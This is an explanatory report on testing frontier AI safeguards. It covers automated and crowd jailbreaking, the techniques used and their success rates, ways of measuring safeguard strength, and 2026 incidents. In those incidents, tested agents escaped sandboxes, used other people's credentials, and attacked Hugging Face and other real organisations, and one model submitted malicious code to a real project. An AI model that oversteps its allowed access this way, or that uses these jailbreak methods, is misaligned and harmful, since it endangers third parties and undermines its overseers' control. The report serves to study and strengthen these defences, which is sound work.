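| Replication | Copies that nobody can switch off | Separate components in a controlled environment | Over 60% success, from under 5% | The complete chain, identity checks, human defenders |
| Fraud, child safety, self-harm | Harmful messages and images | Requests that the model should handle safely | GPT-6 Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on fraud requests | For fraud, whether victims would pay |

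### Which domains developers track

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI research. They differ on most of the rest.

OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic tests hacking ability extensively, but its 2025 policy set no threshold for cyber operations and listed them as a subject for further investigation. Google's weapons threshold includes nuclear and radiological weapons, while Anthropic's current weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons, along with autonomous replication, among its "research categories", risks it studies but has set no thresholds for.

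OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, in 2023, and dropped it in April 2025. The company now addresses persuasion through rules on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Anthropic's 2024 policy left persuasion out because the company thought it was not yet understood well enough. Google has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's general reason for leaving out lesser harms is that a high bar ensures "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". This is a fair argument for keeping the list short, since a conversation that moves someone's opinion by 13 points, most of which wears off within a year, is far less severe than thousands of deaths. But hundreds of billions of dollars in damage also meets OpenAI's bar, and many small frauds could add up to a very large sum.

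Anthropic's reason is less convincing today. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models' persuasiveness with that of skilled humans, with money at stake and a follow-up months later. No one has published as thorough a test of models' nuclear weapons capabilities. But how a lead of a few points in a paid chat translates into harm remains poorly understood. Setting a threshold would require an answer, and without a threshold, no test result commits a developer to stronger safeguards.

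## Testing whether the safeguards hold

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons. It still released the model, relying on refusals, classifiers and monitoring to stop attackers from using those capabilities. Once testers have found a dangerous capability, they switch the safeguards back on and measure how much effort is needed to reach it.

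Red teams should attack the layers of safeguards separately as well as together. If refusals stop 90% of attacks and classifiers stop 95% of the rest, only 0.5% get through (0.1 × 0.05). But a request disguised well enough to fool the model may fool the classifier for the same reason. If the classifiers stop only 60% of the rest, 4% get through, eight times as many. A test of the whole system can also hide a weak layer, as SecureBio found when GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers masked a fault in its refusals.

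Attacks fall into a few broad classes. Help Net Security reported that five techniques produced most of the results in the Cisco study of longer conversations: role-play, ambiguous context, rewording a refused request, splitting a request into parts, and gradual escalation. Other attackers use software to search for wording that a person would be unlikely to think of. Attackers can also target agents with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.

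### Automated red teaming

A person can try perhaps a few hundred prompts a day. Automated red teaming hands the work to a second model, the attacker, in a loop:

1. The attacker receives a goal, which is a harmful request that the target model should refuse.
2. It writes a prompt meant to get the target to comply.
3. The target answers.
4. A judge, usually a third model, scores whether the answer meets the goal.
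5. Training software rewards the attacker according to the score, which makes similar prompts more likely next time.

If the reward depends only on success, the attacker ends up repeating one method. Suppose it can use three methods, which work 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. It gets the most reward by using the 30% method every time. The developer then gets thousands of copies of one attack, fixes one weakness and doesn't find the other two.

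Researchers therefore add a reward for varying the attacks. Suppose each attack also earns a bonus of 0.6 times the share of earlier attacks that used a different method. If the attacker has only ever used the best method, another attack with that method still earns 0.3 on average, while one with the worst method now earns 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The attacker therefore starts to switch, and it settles on using the best method for half of its attacks, the middle one for a third and the worst for a sixth, at which point all three earn an average of 0.6 per attack.

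With any bonus above 0.6, the attacker would do better by inventing new methods that never work. One remedy is to give the bonus only when the attack succeeds, though an attacker that rarely succeeds then has little to learn from.

Perez and colleagues, who introduced this method in 2022, ran into the repetition problem when they used reinforcement learning to make their question-writing model better at provoking DeepMind's chatbot. One trained version got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, up from 3.7% before this training. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned to ask repeatedly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

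OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes two ways attackers fail: they repeat known methods or produce new ones that don't work. In OpenAI's solution, one capable model brainstorms goals, such as getting advice on how to steal a car, and a separate attacker learns to achieve each goal over a series of attempts. The attacker's reward combines a moderation model's score, a rule written for that goal, and a bonus for differing from earlier attempts. The rule is important because a moderation model alone could reward the attacker for eliciting any offensive reply, even one unrelated to stealing cars.

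### Software that designs the attacker

In OpenAI's method, people still decide how the attacker works. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) automated that decision too. GPT-5 was given the code and scores of two existing attack systems and wrote several new ones. Each new system attempted a small set of attack goals. The best one went on to a full test and joined the archive that GPT-5 used to design the next generation. The systems also kept records of failed and successful prompts so that later generations didn't waste time on known failures.

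The score was the attack success rate

ASR = average over all goals of J(T(A(I)), I),

where I is the harmful goal, A(I) is the prompt that the attack system produces for it, T is the target's answer, and J is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares the result with three earlier methods on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Attack method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
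|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| AdvReasoning | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 36% | 62% | 83% |
| Self-Refine | 4% | 14% | 58% |

Self-Refine was one of the two designs in the starting archive, so the search improved greatly on its starting point. The three targets are small open-weight models, which the team ran locally without any developer's classifiers or monitoring. More worryingly, the evolved systems also scored 100% on larger models, namely GPT-5.1 and two DeepSeek models.

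These percentages are the share of goals for which an attack system found at least one prompt that worked. The system could query the target and the judge repeatedly and stop at its first success, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that every prompt succeeded. Scores were also lower on StrongREJECT, which gives more weight to the quality of the answers and grades them from 0 to 1. AgenticRed averaged 0.58 and 0.59 on the Llama models and 0.85 on Qwen.

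Yuan and colleagues also ran a version of the search that favoured attacks very different in meaning from earlier successful ones. Successful attacks became steadily more varied, and a developer needs that variety to fix more than one weakness at a time.

### Errors by the judge

An automated attacker finds answers that the judge accepts, and these may not be the answers the developer is worried about. Yuan and colleagues found that their judge agreed with a majority vote of people 88.5% of the time. It accepted 93% of the answers that people considered successful attacks, but also a quarter of those they considered failures.

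These error rates matter most for a well-protected model. If 2% of attacks really succeed, the judge would accept nearly all of the successes and a quarter of the failures, and would report a success rate of about 26%. The actual error would probably be smaller, because most failures against a well-protected model are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. About 74% of the answers in the sample that people checked were successes, so many of the failures in it may have been borderline cases.

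Repeated search makes judge errors worse. If a system stops at the first answer the judge accepts, every attempt is another chance for a false success. An attacker trained on the judge's scores can learn to produce answers that look harmful but contain nothing useful. People should therefore check a sample of the reported successes, especially those from late in the search.

Even checking for technical detail may not be enough to tell whether an answer is correct. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) examined a method that scores answers about chemical weapons by looking for important technical keywords. When they planted realistic mistakes in good answers, the keyword method lowered the score for only 10.5% of them. A method in which a model compared each part of an answer with reference answers caught 50.9%.

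The comparison method also agreed with human experts 88% of the time. Keywords agreed with them 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 72% from always choosing the longer answer. Published, expert-checked procedures for harmless chemicals contained only about 40% of the expected keywords, while a model's own answers contained 82%. A tester who relied on keywords could therefore count a useless answer as a breach and miss a correct one written in a different style.

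### Public contests

Contests can recruit thousands of people to attack models, and people find attacks that automated systems don't. In 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, ran a challenge with UK AISI in which every model tested proved vulnerable. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours.

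About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the challenge described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). That rate is less reassuring than it sounds because attackers can easily make many attempts. The researchers later reused the best attacks as a benchmark, and nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

Most of the rules were ones a business would give an agent, such as not revealing private data or making forbidden payments. The challenge is therefore strong evidence that persistent people can make agents break rules, but weaker evidence about whether they can get help with weapons, which developers guard against heavily. Zou and colleagues also found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, so developers can't expect the problem to go away as models improve.

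Gray Swan has kept running contests and paid participants more than $1 million in prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in the contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per attempt. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Participants varied widely in skill. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. A typical member of the public would do much worse than the 2.8% average, and the best participants presumably do far better. A developer whose threat model involves a skilled attacker would learn more from the success rate of the top hundred participants than from the average.

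### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has used bounties to test a defence described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content that distinguishes, for instance, ordinary chemistry from chemical weapons. Language models used the list to write harmful and harmless examples, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checks what the user sends, and the other scores the answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway. When Anthropic learns of a new danger, it can change the list and generate new examples.

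For the bounty test, Anthropic chose ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none succeeded.

But this prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable, so Anthropic built a less strict version. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

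Anthropic then opened a demonstration of the newer system to the public for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions. Four people got it to answer all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The prototype had withstood a similar number of hours of testing, which suggests that Anthropic gave up some protection for usability. The two tests aren't directly comparable, though, because they had different participants, questions and scoring.

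On a service with 10 million conversations a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate would mean 38,000 more refusals a day. These would fall on a small group of people. If one conversation in 50 concerned biology or chemistry and all the extra refusals fell there, users would lose 19% of those conversations. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* describes how Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Developers should therefore measure wrong refusals among biologists and chemists as well as across all traffic. The harmless prompts in Scale AI's Fortress benchmark are useful for this.

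Anthropic has since reduced the compute its safeguards need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

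### Measuring the strength of a safeguard

Testers report a safeguard's strength in three main ways: the attack success rate per attempt, the chance of a successful attack within a fixed budget, and the number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak. A safeguard can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

For weapons, where one answer is seldom enough, a model with a lower attack success rate may well be more dangerous if it has a universal jailbreak, a prompt that works on almost any question. For example, if 3% of attacks on one model succeed and each success answers only one question, an attacker who needs 30 answers has to make about 1,000 attempts, any of which could get the account banned. A second model, on which only 0.1% of attacks succeed, is 30 times safer by the per-attempt rate. But if an expert can find a universal jailbreak for it in five hours, getting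 the same 30 answers takes those five hours and then 30 messages.

The per-attempt success rate is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, and the large number of attempts lets testers estimate it precisely. Testing whether an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts is closer to a real attack. Gray Swan measures prompt injection by whether an attacker succeeds against an agent within 15 attempts. According to iAfrica, attackers did so 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 17% per attempt would produce Nemotron's figure.

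For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, measured how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the results.

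| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Attacks were much more likely to succeed when experts guided them. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. FAR.AI thinks the models that held up did so mainly because they had several independent layers of protection.

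The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the cost of building it. FAR.AI describes the figures as a rough measure of difficulty, and it did not test how useful the answers would have been to an attacker.

Expert hours are the most direct measure of the effort a determined attacker would need. In December 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that UK AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

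These figures show that a well-prepared team could still get past the safeguards in less than a working day. They don't show that progress stopped between December and May, because they may concern different models and subjects, and the newspaper doesn't say whether the six-hour attack was universal.

The hours needed to get past safeguards also depend heavily on the team. UK AISI's experts have their own tools and know which methods worked on earlier models. In one session described by The Indian Express, they used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for a biological weapon. An expert hour with such a tool isn't comparable to one without it, so testers should report how much computing they used along with the hours.

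Hours describe only the first discovery, too. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker needs a few minutes to copy it, at least until the developer responds. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks takes this into account. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, it gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on four points:

- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. A 3 means that the model performs about as well as one without safeguards.
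- Capability scope is the range of tasks the jailbreak works for. A 3 requires at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.
- Ease of deployment is how little skill and supervision the jailbreak needs.
- Ease of discovery ranges from attacks that require special access or a lot of computing power to ones that anyone can look up.

The capability gain limits the final rating, so a jailbreak that is easy to find but offers nothing new can't rank as critical. This corrects a weakness of the other measures, which count breaches without accounting for how much they help an attacker. But the gain is also the hardest of the four to measure, since it requires comparing the jailbreak with everything else an attacker could use. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

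### GPT-6.2's weaker resistance

A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces, but GPT-6 Astra was clearly harder to jailbreak than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra still complied with the other 8.5%, but that is about a fifth of Sol's rate.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol then resisted jailbreaks less well, and OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries, the lines between what a model will answer and what it will decline, for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz describes this as a partial remedy. If a developer makes a model decline more borderline requests, an attacker has to disguise a harmful request more thoroughly, but the disguise may still work, and some people with legitimate questions will be refused.

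OpenAI can apply the stricter line selectively. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra already refused a broader range of requests from accounts the company had flagged as high risk. With GPT-6.2, the company planned to limit the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller group of approved customers. Both measures reduce the burden on ordinary users, but they depend on OpenAI identifying the right accounts.

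Developers use regression tests, rerunning old jailbreaks on each new model to check whether its safeguards have weakened. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and added new rounds of automated red teaming. Without these tests, a known jailbreak can go unnoticed in a new model. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including chemical and biological weapons.

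### Gray Swan's tracker

Outsiders usually have to rely on developers to report a decline like GPT-6.2's. Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December to publish independent results. Its 17 benchmarks cover subjects from weapons to agents that cheat on their tasks. Two measure how well 54 models resist jailbreaks that ask for help with chemical or biological weapons, in single prompts and longer conversations. The table gives the published chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against each of three recent models. The last column is a calculation that assumes attempts are independent.

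| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

Gemini 4 Neon's biology safeguards look about twice as easy to break in one attempt as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but an attacker would probably break either model's within 50 attempts. This fits the tracker's own finding, reported by iAfrica, that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

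The 50-attempt figures are only illustrative. A safeguard that stops one version of an attack will probably stop similar versions, which makes the true figures lower. An attacker who learns from each failure would raise them. On a real service, the developer might ban the account long before the fiftieth attempt, so a test with no risk of a ban leaves out one of the main safeguards.

Gray Swan has some commercial interest in these results because it sells protection for AI systems and tests models privately for developers. But it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's model came last in both the November contest and the prompt injection test, which is a good sign for Gray Swan's independence. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders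 from checking whether the questions would help someone make a weapon.

### Attacks nobody tried

A safeguard test only covers the kinds of attack it includes. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual statistical rule, no more than about 0.2% of attacks of the same kind would succeed. But a real attacker can use other kinds, and FAR.AI deliberately left out more complex attacks that adapt to the model's replies. It states that its results don't certify any model as secure.

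In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack defences whose developers had reported attack success rates below 10% for automated single prompts. The human attackers, who could use several turns of conversation, succeeded more than 70% of the time. Because they differed from the earlier attacks in both respects, the comparison doesn't show whether being human or having several turns mattered more. The earlier scores were correct for the attacks tested, but they made the defences look much more robust than they were.

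Testers can reduce this problem by giving different teams the same target, paying for new methods, and holding back some classes of attack while the developer builds its defences. Stopping a class of attack the developer never saw is better evidence that a defence works than stopping another thousand attacks of a familiar class. Testers can't measure how many methods remain undiscovered.

If one model refuses a request, an attacker can take it to another, and FAR.AI's results suggest that this would cost less than $300 for some models. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a safeguarded model's harmless outputs can improve an open-weight model's harmful skills, so safeguarding one model does not cap the risk.

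## Keeping the tests themselves safe

A test for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. Testers take the most capable model available, turn off its safeguards, give it tools and reward it for breaking into systems. They let it work for hours and restart it when it fails. If anything connects the test to real systems, the model may attack those too.

To prevent this, testers use a sandbox, which OpenAI describes as an isolated virtual computer that carries out the model's actions and limits what they can affect. A sandbox that almost always holds may still not be good enough, because developers run so many tests. Suppose an agent finds a way out in one run in 10,000. Over 20,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is

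1 − 0.9999^20,000 = 86%.

If agents can pass on what they find, the runs aren't independent, and one escape makes others more likely.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards and was running the models in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the sandbox on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find material that would help with their tasks. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue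 AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the escape and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

The following week, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three real organisations during earlier tests, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

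UK AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, during a test in which it asked agents to break into three connected simulated networks with internet access deliberately left on. It later identified 19 actions that went beyond the test. Two were by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026). The model used real outside accounts and services, and at one point made attack code reachable from the public internet. That set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. The other 17 actions were by another company's models. In a more serious case from UK AISI's testing, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, but the project's owner spotted the code and rejected it.

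Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, was running capture-the-flag challenges that it believed were offline. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. By 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, but it was still investigating. It also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment. Meta said one of its models had carried out a similar attack, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) names Google among the companies affected.

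The known harm is much smaller than what a criminal could have done with the same access, but there may be more cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the 80 may include incidents outside testing.

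### Testers' mistakes and models' conduct

The table separates people's mistakes from the models' actions. It includes an escape from an OpenAI training run in September because developers use similar sandboxes for training and testing.

| Case | What people got wrong | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Relied on a service with unknown flaws and let tests continue after early alarms | Broke through the barrier and attacked real companies |
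| UK AISI, July | Left the internet on without rules for using it | Used real accounts and services that the task didn't require |
| Irregular and OpenAI's model, July | Left the test online and gave the target a real site's name | Attacked the real site as if it were the target |
| Anthropic's three cases, from April | Misconfigured the tests | Attacked real organisations |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Misconfigured a network service | Exploited the mistake to get limited internet access |

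Irregular's case comes closest to pure misconfiguration. The testers had told the model that it had no internet access, so it had good reason to think the site was part of the exercise. UK AISI's case is mixed. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

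In the Hugging Face case, the agents defeated a barrier that OpenAI had built to stop them, then used strangers' credentials. But OpenAI's staff had also missed chances to prevent the incident, a problem that a stronger sandbox would not have fixed. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. They repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

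Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing their own goals, and that OpenAI's models were trying to do well on the benchmark. Both explanations are plausible, and they affect how developers should train their models. They make little difference to containment, because a model that will attack anything that might help with its task is unsafe to test near real systems, whatever its aim.

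Understanding AI points out that many of the models involved were running without their usual protections, and that the public versions would almost certainly refuse to do the same. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. The Hugging Face case is in one way better evidence of capability than a cyber range, because the target was a real company with its own defenders. They noticed the attack and stopped it, but only after the agents had got far into the company's systems.

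### What developers changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes stricter isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. OpenAI redesigned its networks so that an agent that breaks one barrier still can't reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

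OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the July activity as unsafe. Testers have to turn off the software that blocks dangerous answers, but they can leave on software that tracks the agent and stops it if it leaves the test environment.

The new barriers failed on 20 September, when a model in training found the misconfigured network service. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It then had teams of agents running on its best hacking models attack its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines, and a way for isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI reported that the agents found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors.

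That claim does not rule out difficult routes, or routes that the monitors would notice but that someone would still have to close in time. The next model may also find weaknesses that these agents missed, so OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep repeating the exercise.

In October OpenAI announced that it had ended live internet access for frontier models in training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now use a large collection of saved web pages instead. In November it published rules for research, use by its own staff and public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

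*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system that can stop jobs involving agents. Researchers must link every such job to an approved safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable). Each time the job needs output from a model, the software checks with a central service called Control Room that the job may continue. Control Room can cut off a job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to the models.

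The 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to intervene. In July, the delay came from noticing the problem and deciding it was serious. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and are expected to pause the job if they can't. This could take about an hour in total, far less than eleven days but still long enough for an agent to do damage. The automatic stop removes some of that delay if the detectors work.

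These rules are strictest during research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI may give a model access to the internet, internal messages and code once it lets staff use the model, and it then relies more on monitoring and the model's training.

Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. Irregular paused the tests in which its incident had occurred. Pauses like these prevent further accidents, but they also mean that outsiders learn less about new models. UK AISI continued testing and kept its later range, Zero Energy, offline.

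### What an isolated test loses

UK AISI had left internet access on in July because a model without the tools and information that attackers get online may score lower than it would when attackers use it. Saved web pages are a partial substitute, since a model can search and read them but can't use them to open an account or see how a live service responds.

Isolation can also make a task impossible by accident. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files on the internet, but it couldn't reach those files. It kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into one of the few services available to it. Testers should therefore check that a model can finish every task with what is inside the sandbox. This makes the score more meaningful and gives the model less reason to look for a way out.

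Another objection to physically disconnecting data centres is that it would be impractical. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said research teams would have to be stationed inside the data centres. He doubted that the extra safety would justify this. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which all need different tools. OpenAI chose layers of software and network barriers instead, which are more practical but depend on software that a capable model might defeat.

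An offline test has one advantage for measurement, because the model can't look up the answers.

For most tests, testers could put the necessary tools and documents in the sandbox beforehand. They could then repeat a few runs with access to a short list of approved sites while a person watches. Comparing the scores would give some idea of how much the offline tests understate the model's ability. UK AISI's incident suggests that the instructions for those runs should state exactly what the model may do online.

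### Who sees the dangerous material

In biology and chemistry, the main danger is that the test material leaks. A set of expert questions with an answer key shows which knowledge matters and may supply some of it. The model's answers can be more dangerous, because a version without safeguards might write something more useful than the key. Testers therefore have to protect their records of the model's answers as carefully as the questions.

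Anthropic concluded from its 2023 biology project that such work needs trusted outside partners and strong information security. It briefed governments and other AI developers on the details, but did not publish the questions, answers or scores. It also began testing a process for developers to report such risks to one another, and wanted new, impartial organisations to run national security tests with their own safeguards for sensitive information.

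Evaluators may also want to keep their questions from the developer so that it can't train on them. This is difficult when the developer hosts the model, because every question goes through its computers. The evaluator then has to trust the developer not to store or use the questions.

One way to check secret work is to let outsiders see it under agreed conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations access to some of its internal models, data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees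 tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

These terms are better than silence because readers will know roughly how much is missing. But if OpenAI removes the evidence behind a conclusion, readers have to take Apollo's word for it instead of OpenAI's.

### How much to publish

The best argument for publishing more is that other people can act on it. Developers can look for the same fault in their own systems, and outsiders can find errors in a test before anyone relies on it. According to ITPro, the Hugging Face revelations prompted a wave of similar admissions. Anthropic's cases went back to April, but it disclosed them only after OpenAI disclosed its own.

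Nobody can take back a dangerous method after publishing it. Publishing a test's questions also spoils the test for later models, and even a table of scores might show an attacker which model to use.

The risk of publishing a weakness depends heavily on whether defenders can fix it before attackers use it. In cybersecurity they often can. After its agents took over a service by exploiting a flaw, OpenAI reported the flaw to the service's maker on 6 July and published its technical report the following month. With most biological knowledge there is nothing to fix, and a method that works today will still work in ten years. But some biological safeguards can be improved. If an agent defeats the software that screens DNA orders, for instance, testers can tell the screening companies privately so that they can improve it.

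Developers can publish full accounts of most cyber incidents once the flaws are fixed, but should keep dangerous biological questions and answers private permanently. In both fields, they could reveal more about how they ran a test, including the model version, the number of attempts and who judged the answers. For example, OpenAI's account of the UK AISI incident gives the number of unsanctioned actions but not the number of runs, so readers can't tell whether the models misbehaved in most runs or very few.

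## Who does the testing, and how findings decide a release

A developer controls who can test a model before release, because nobody else has a copy. It can rely on its own staff, hire individual experts, bring in an independent evaluator such as SecureBio, give a government institute access, or invite the public to attack the model. The table shows typical arrangements.

| Tester | Access | Time | Main expertise | Who publishes | Dependence on the developer |
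|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Every version, plus internal records | All through development | The model and how it was trained | The company | Complete |
| Hired experts | Whatever versions the company offers | Rounds over weeks or months | A field such as virology | Usually the company, in a system card | The company selects and instructs them |
| Independent evaluators | Often a safeguard-free version | Days or weeks | Designing and running tests | The evaluator, within agreed limits | They need permission for early access |
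| Government institutes | Often a safeguard-free version | Weeks or months | Security, sometimes with secret knowledge | The institute, except for secret findings | Public money, but access usually rests on an agreement |
| Public crowds | Usually a model with its safeguards on | Days to months | Jailbreaking, with very uneven skill | Usually whoever runs the contest | Low, unless the developer runs the contest |

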